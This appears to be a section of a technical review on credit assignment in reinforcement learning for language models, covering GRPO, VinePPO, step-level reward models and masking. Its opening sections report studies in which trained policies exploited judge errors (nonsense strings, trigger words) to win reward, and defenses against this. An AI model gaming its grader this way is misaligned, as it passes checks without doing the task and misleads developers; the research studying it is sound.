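### How training finds a grader's errors

A pattern that a judge wrongly accepts has no effect on training until the model writes it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often a policy produced each known pattern by how often the judge accepted it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several judges, and the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

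This is close to what the expected gradient predicts. The average gradient on a choice's logit is the choice's probability times its learned advantage. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$ and the average answer with probability $q$, the pattern's advantage is $f-q$. If $f$ is 0.6, the advantage is about $+0.43$ on problems the model solves 17% of the time and $-0.16$ on problems it solves 76% of the time. These are roughly the success rates on Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems, and the policy exploited patterns only on the hard ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives a rare acceptance more weight.

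The original model almost never produced the patterns, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on them. The experiment therefore shows which error a policy finds first when it can easily find several, but not how often ordinary training leads it to one. It also shows that a judge's accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will exploit it. In three runs on hard problems, using the same three starting policies for each judge, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy every time and a judge with 93.3% accuracy only once.

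Karpathy told Patel about a case in which training alone led to such an error. A model was learning mathematics from a judge's scores when its reward suddenly jumped to the maximum, as if it could solve every problem. The judge was giving full marks to answers that began sensibly and then turned into strings such as "dhdhdhdh". According to Karpathy, the judge's training had not included such text, so nothing constrained how it scored those answers. He gave no details of the models or the number of runs, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is.

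One response is to add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy expects the retrained judge to have other weaknesses, though perhaps harder ones to find. An experiment in *Checking the Checkers* fits this expectation. Fine-tuning judges on patterns that had fooled them cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found patterns that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

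Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty grader with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact grader for one update in every ten was enough to ensure that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one in every two. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty grader then gave every answer the same score, so the models could learn only from the exact grader's updates.

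### Why these errors are hard to locate

When a failed answer scores 0.5, you can't tell from the score whether it reflects real progress, a confident opening or a tidy summary. Averaging over many attempts can separate the effects of different steps, but it cannot separate true reward from error. In the running example, a perfect grader would produce the same average scores, 0.40 after G and 0.55 after B, if B really succeeded 55% of the time. No amount of training data with only the learned score can distinguish that case from grader error.

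Checking some answers by hand against the true result can reveal the judge's error, which averages 0.45 after B and zero after G. The error after B varies little, so ten answers with each opening would usually show the difference. But the reviewer would first have to sort the answers by opening. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the cause could be any of thousands of choices, or a combination such as an elegant method followed by a confident ending. Testing 1,000 unrelated features at the usual 5% level would flag about 50 of them by chance.

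An overall error rate does not show whether the errors are equal across all choices or favour one of them. A rate measured before training can also become outdated. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge that had no reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues replace one sentence of an answer with alternatives and record how much the reward model's score changes. This shows which sentences affect the score, but not whether they should. Replacing the decisive line of a correct proof should lower the score a lot, but removing an empty assurance that the result is right might do so too. Distinguishing these cases requires the true reward for the answer before and after the change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also warn that dividing a noisy score too finely among tokens can amplify the noise.

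In Karpathy's example, the nonsense was easy to see once someone read the answers, but its effect on the sensible text before it was less visible. When only some answers ended in nonsense, an opening gained credit if it made that ending more likely, whether or not its mathematics was sound. Once every answer received full marks, openings received no credit, so training did nothing to keep them correct.

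## Methods that give credit to single steps

Many methods replace the single score for an answer with separate credit for each step. Some estimate a step's advantage more precisely without changing the average update. Training on more answers could give the same precision, so the value of these methods depends on the resources they need. Others change the average update, usually so that correct steps lose less probability when the answer fails. Training on more answers would not reproduce that change, and whether it is an improvement depends on what the developer wants.

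### Values from fresh continuations

The most direct way to measure a step's effect is to finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, turn this into a training method. They split each sampled answer into reasoning steps and feed the text up to each boundary back into the current model, which writes $K$ new continuations. The mean reward of the continuations is the estimated value $\hat V$ of that prefix, and every token in step $a$ receives the weight

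$$\hat A(s,a)=\hat V(sa)-\hat V(s)$$

After the last step, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(sa)$. The default is $K=9$. The model does not train on the continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

Before clipping, this does not change the expected gradient for any $K\ge1$. The average of $\hat V(sa)$ is $Q(s,a)$, and $\hat V(s)$ is a valid baseline because its continuations do not depend on the step the original answer took at $s$. In the running example, the weight on opening G still averages $0.15$, but with nine continuations its standard deviation falls from $0.49$ to $0.22$. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as making the same kind of estimate only at the prompt.

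Small effects are still hard to detect in a single answer. If a step raises the chance of success from about 50% to 55%, about 800 continuations from each of the two prefixes are needed to put the estimated difference two standard errors above zero. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how often a few continuations give the right sign, using diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. On school mathematics problems, the sign of a segment's estimated credit agreed with a 32-continuation reference 74.4% of the time with 2 continuations, 92.3% with 8 and 94.8% with 16. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of small samples, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations.

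The estimates are noisiest early in an answer, where most of the text is still to come. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) notes that they converge to the outcome reward late in the answer, and takes this as support for GRPO's practice of assigning that reward to every token. At that stage the outcome is a good estimate of $Q$ but a poor estimate of the advantage, which is usually close to zero. The difference between $Q$ and the advantage cancels in expectation, as a baseline does.

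If a model uses tools, the developer has to save and reload the environment as well as the text, because feeding back a transcript does not undo a purchase or restore an edited file. Zhang adds that even for plain text, re-feeding a prefix may not recreate the exact internal state the model originally continued from, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the noise this causes.

### How accurate learned critics are

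Kazemnejad and colleagues also used continuations to check PPO's critic. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and took the mean of 256 continuations as the true value of each prefix. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, and VinePPO's estimates by 0.03. GRPO's baseline, which is the same number for the whole answer, was off by 0.15.

The critic did much worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so barely more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where continuation estimates became more accurate. They suggest that early prefixes resemble the training data, while later ones vary too much for the critic to generalize.

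This critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But it could have achieved that by predicting which problems were hard, without distinguishing the steps that helped from those that didn't. The ranking test is more relevant here because it measures errors that differ between steps, which can bias the gradient.

Another of their measurements suggests that few steps matter. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate from nine continuations can't be that close to a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, which fits their finding that most steps had little or no advantage.

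### Fewer updates or a higher final level

If misplaced credit is only noise, training with better credit estimates should reach the same accuracy in fewer updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared methods after the same number of training answers, 64 per question, and gave VinePPO the settings they had tuned for PPO. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt. RhoMath 1.1B is the smaller of the two models.

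| Model and problems | Before | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO learned faster than PPO and reached a higher final accuracy. It matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates on the small model and 2.8 times fewer on the large one. Each update took up to five times as long on the small model and twice as long on the large one, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy in a third of PPO's total time on the small model and two thirds on the large one.

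A comparison within VinePPO suggests that noise, rather than bias, explains the other methods' lower final scores. Using more continuations reduces the noise in the weights without changing their average. On MATH, RhoMath 1.1B reached 19.9% with one continuation per boundary, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Noise can therefore lower the final score of a run of fixed length. Because every run stopped at 64 answers per question, the experiment does not show whether the noisier methods would have caught up.

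VinePPO also scored higher on test problems than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Longer training would not necessarily remove that difference, because a model learns little more from a problem it already solves reliably. PPO may also have been biased, if it used its critic's predictions in place of later rewards as well as for a baseline.

### What the continuations cost

Counting training answers favours VinePPO, because its continuations do not count. Suppose an answer has ten steps of equal length that contribute equally to the variance of the reward. Nine continuations from the prompt and from each of the nine later boundaries contain about as many tokens as 50 complete answers. In return, the average squared weight on a step falls from $\text{Var}(R)$ to

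$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{9}+\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{10}$$

where the first term is the remaining estimation noise and the second is the squared advantage. If all steps have score functions of similar size, the variance of the gradient falls by a factor of about 4.7. Training on 50 more answers would have reduced it by a factor of about 50.

Training on a token takes more compute than generating it, which makes the comparison more favorable to continuations. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) counts two operations per model parameter for each token the model samples and six for each token in an update. By that count, each training answer takes about 13 times as much compute with continuations as without them. Using the same compute for 13 ordinary answers would still reduce the variance more than the continuations do.

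Continuations do better when an early step decides the outcome, because all continuations sampled after that step then get the same reward. If only the second of the ten steps matters, two continuations per boundary reduce the variance by a factor of 4 and multiply the compute by 3.75, so the lower variance roughly offsets the extra compute.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared step-level rewards with ordinary GRPO at the same token budget. Continuation-based rewards worked better per update, but 91% of their tokens went to generating continuations, so the budget allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO. With answers cut into six segments, these rewards did not match ordinary GRPO on any of the models, whatever the number of continuations, although some of the comparisons rely on extrapolated learning curves. A learned critic, which needs no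 continuations, finished within 0.02 of GRPO.

The ratio of 584 to 50 suggests that the budget counted generated tokens. If it had also counted updates at the rates in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, an update with continuations would have used about 3.5 times as much of the budget as an ordinary one, instead of nearly 12 times. The result is still the best available evidence on how much compute continuations take, and it agrees with the calculation above. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured total time on the same hardware, but they did not give GRPO or PPO larger batches to use the time that VinePPO spent on continuations.

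Reusing the continuations as training data offsets some of the compute needed to generate them. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version that discards them, as VinePPO does, and another that reuses them by arranging all samples in a tree. Several segments branch from each prefix, and each segment's value is the average reward of the answers below it. Comparing segments with the same parent gives each prefix its own baseline. However, answers in a tree share their openings, so the model tries fewer different openings for the same number of tokens.

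Tree-style branching can also bring back a normalization problem. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) analyses a method that averages the rewards of several continuations after each shared context, then divides the results by their standard deviation across the group. Because averaged rewards take more than two values, this division can change the direction of the update.

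Ordinary GRPO gets some step-level information without separate step-level rewards. When several answers in a group begin with the same prefix, the weights on that prefix add up to the number of those answers times the difference between their mean reward and the group's mean reward. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that standard GRPO already contains a rich step-level signal, and questions whether adding step-level rewards to its objective is necessary.

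Another way to save tokens is to search a failed attempt for a single turning point, the first step after which the model can no longer succeed. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) does this by sampling continuations from the middle of the attempt, keeping the half that must contain the turning point, and repeating. A 64-step attempt needs about 6 such tests instead of 64. But a few failed continuations are weak evidence that the model can no longer succeed. From a prefix with a 10% chance of success, four continuations all fail about 66% of the time.

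### Step-level reward models and judges

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, is a network that scores each step of an answer. The meaning of the score depends on the model's training labels. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of work. In one, people label each step by hand, and in the other, the labels come from continuations of the answer. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer.

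Yang and colleagues cite a finding that continuation labels are often worse than human labels. This may be partly because the two measure different things. In the earlier case of a sound method that the model rarely completes, a person would approve the step, but most continuations would fail. Continuation labels also go out of date as the policy improves, unless the developer collects new ones.

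How training uses the step scores also matters. If it adds them all to the reward, a model can get a higher reward by writing more safe but unnecessary steps. Zhang describes a method called PURE, which instead gives each step the lowest score from that step onward, so that high scores on good steps cannot offset a low score on a bad one.

A scoring model can also be harmless. Let $F(s)$ be its score for prefix $s$, with $F=0$ once the answer is finished. Suppose training rewards each step with the change in $F$ and gives each token the sum of all later rewards. The intermediate scores cancel, and the total weight on token $t$ is

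$$R+\sum_{j=t}^{T}\left(F(s_{j+1})-F(s_j)\right)=R-F(s_t)$$

The score now acts as a baseline, so even an inaccurate model leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If training instead credits each step only with the change in $F$ across it, the model's errors can bias the gradient, as a critic's errors can.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses such changes as step-level credit. Its model learns the probability of eventual success from each prefix, using only whether finished answers were right, so the method is meant to estimate the true advantage. The model also scores likely tokens that the policy did not choose, and training updates those too without generating more text. The paper reports that the model locates errors and selects among finished answers better than earlier models of this type. The ranking test in *VinePPO* suggests also comparing the predicted values of alternative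 steps with the results of fresh continuations. Zhang requires this check in general, and treats critics, step-level models and judges as only proxies for credit until they have been calibrated this way.

### Sparing correct steps in failed answers

A mask sets the weight on selected steps to zero. The most direct way to avoid penalizing good steps is to find the correct steps in a failed answer and mask them.

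In the running example, suppose the mask exempts G in every failure. G's average weight then comes only from successes and equals $0.4\times0.75=0.30$, twice its true advantage of $0.15$. The next table shows what happens when a mask exempts one opening, the other, or both, with the baseline at 0.25.

| Exempt from penalties | Average weight on G | Average weight on B | Average push on G's logit |
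|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| G | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.113 |
| B | +0.15 | +0.075 | +0.019 |
| Both | +0.30 | +0.075 | +0.056 |

If both openings are correct and a mask exempts both from penalties in failed trajectories, only successful trajectories update them, and the average update still points in the direction of the true gradient. A mask changes that direction only when it treats the choices that follow the same prefix differently.

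Now let B be the sound method that the model completes 10% of the time and G the shortcut that works 40% of the time. Exempting B cuts the average push towards the shortcut from $0.075$ to $0.019$. With B exempt, the push is $0.075-0.225\,b$, so it would reverse if the baseline $b$ exceeded one third.

Over a long run, if the baseline follows the success rate, it rises as the model learns to use the shortcut. The push reaches zero when the model takes the shortcut 78% of the time and succeeds on a third of its attempts. Without the mask, the shortcut's share would approach 100% and the success rate 40%. The mask lowers the success rate by almost 7 percentage points, but the model keeps using the sound method in 22% of its attempts. It might get better at the method through practice, and the method may be worth having for its own sake. But the mask has added a preference for correct steps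 over successful ones, which the unmasked update would not produce with any amount of data.

Exempting B from the penalty is equivalent to giving failures that contain B a reward of $b$ and applying it only to that step. The threshold of one third is the same as the one at which the worse opening looked better to a grader that gave partial marks to B's failures, although those marks were an error in the reward and the exemption is deliberate.

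*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit partial credit to failed answers. Its method, VPPO, runs a step-level reward model on each failed answer, but only to find the first incorrect step. The tokens before that step, or a chosen portion of them, receive a reward $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Later tokens receive 0, and all tokens of a right answer receive 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's mean, which gives the correct part of a failed answer a negative weight if $\alpha$ is below the mean. For stronger models, the researchers found it better to raise that negative weight to zero, which masks the correct part instead of penalizing it.

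VPPO uses the model to find the first error because that task has a definite answer, whereas nobody knows what a step's score should be. This also limits how much harm the model's scores can do, although if the model misses certain kinds of errors, VPPO would reward the steps that contain them. VPPO does not check the steps in solutions that reach the right answer, so a wrong step in one of those solutions still gets full credit.

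Of 3,000 failed answers from training, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part averaged 34% of the steps. Like the earlier counts of good search steps, these figures do not show that the average update penalizes correct steps.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether continuing from the correct part of a failed answer helps the model solve the problem. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from these correct parts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each failed answer got 32 continuations, or up to 1,024 new attempts per problem. A model with a 0.2% success rate has a 94% chance of failing all 32 attempts, yet an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024, even if the correct parts do not help.

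The case for VPPO is strongest on problems that the model almost never solves. Liu, Yu and colleagues analyse a tree of reasoning steps with $H$ levels and few correct paths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a nearly optimal policy takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples with outcome rewards and at most about $H$ with VPPO's rewards. For $H=20$, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20. With only the outcome, the model must guess a whole correct path before it learns anything, while the detector lets it learn one level at a time. The detector supplies information that failed answers do not contain, so the gain is more than a reduction in noise. The gain also depends on correct steps being the ones that lead to success, which is not true of the sound but difficult method.

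Across several mathematics benchmarks, VPPO did better than outcome-only training and earlier uses of step-level reward models, both with one attempt per problem and with several. This comparison shows that the detector's information was useful. Showing that the detector was worth the compute would also require giving the outcome-only runs extra samples that take as much compute as running the detector.

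### Masks and weights in agents and long answers

Some masks protect fewer good steps than their motivation suggests. Gao and colleagues use step masks to train coding agents that compress their own history. Most of their rules apply to successful attempts, where they remove credit from badly chosen or late compressions and from invalid tool calls. The one rule for failures covers attempts that ran out of space without compressing anything, and it penalizes only the steps near the end where the agent should have compressed but did not.

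This exempts all the earlier steps in such an attempt, even those that contributed to the failure. An early command that prints an enormous log file makes running out of space more likely, so it is partly to blame. The rule removes that blame, and sampling more attempts does not restore it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, reinforcement learning modestly raised the share of issues resolved, from 41.6% to 43.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 60.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The full method beat ordinary GRPO at both sizes, but it also changed how training averages over tokens and attempts, so the comparison does not show how much the masks contributed.

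Feng and colleagues decide which steps to exempt by comparing the answer a model would give before its image tool runs with the one it gives afterwards. If the tool turns a right answer into a wrong one, they penalize the code and the reasoning that follows it but exempt the reasoning before it. The method needs two short extra answers and no judge. However, it can still exempt too much, since reasoning that is right so far may also lead the model to request a misleading crop.

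Long answers often contain intermediate results that a program can check. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, divide each answer wherever the model commits to a result, for example by writing "the answer is" and a number. A segment that ends in the right result gets positive credit even if the final answer is wrong, and a segment that ends in a wrong result gets negative credit. A failed answer that reached the right result along the way also gets part of the reward, and a larger part if the model abandoned that result late.

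With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 57.48% on four mathematics benchmarks, up from 56.95% with GRPO. The gains were 1.5 points on an OLMo model and 4.1 points on Phi-4. Combined with Dr. GRPO, the method raised the Nemotron average from 58.13% to 59.45% but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 50.3% to 47.5%. It uses no extra continuations and no judge, so its comparisons are fairer on compute than most.

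In an ablation, Lee and colleagues removed the partial reward but kept the segment credit, and the average fell to 54.6%, below both ordinary GRPO and the untrained model's 55.65%. Finer credit alone did not help in this case, and the gain depended on changing the reward.

The hindsight weights of Chen and colleagues also change the average update, because they change the size of each token's update but not its sign. The researchers sampled one attempt per prompt for their method and eight for GRPO, and trained both for 100 steps. The table gives the best scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks.

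| Task | GRPO | Hindsight weights | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.07 | 65.73 | 1.21 times faster |
| Code | 40.65 | 38.87 | 1.46 times faster |
| ALFWorld | 65.32 | 62.45 | 2.30 times faster |

Each score comes from a single training run, and the comparison changes the number of attempts, the baseline and the token weights at once. Sampling fewer attempts could explain the speed, and the historical baseline could explain the learning from single attempts. A run with every token weight set to 1 would keep both of those features and restore the unweighted estimator. Chen and colleagues say this control would test the weights, but they did not run it.
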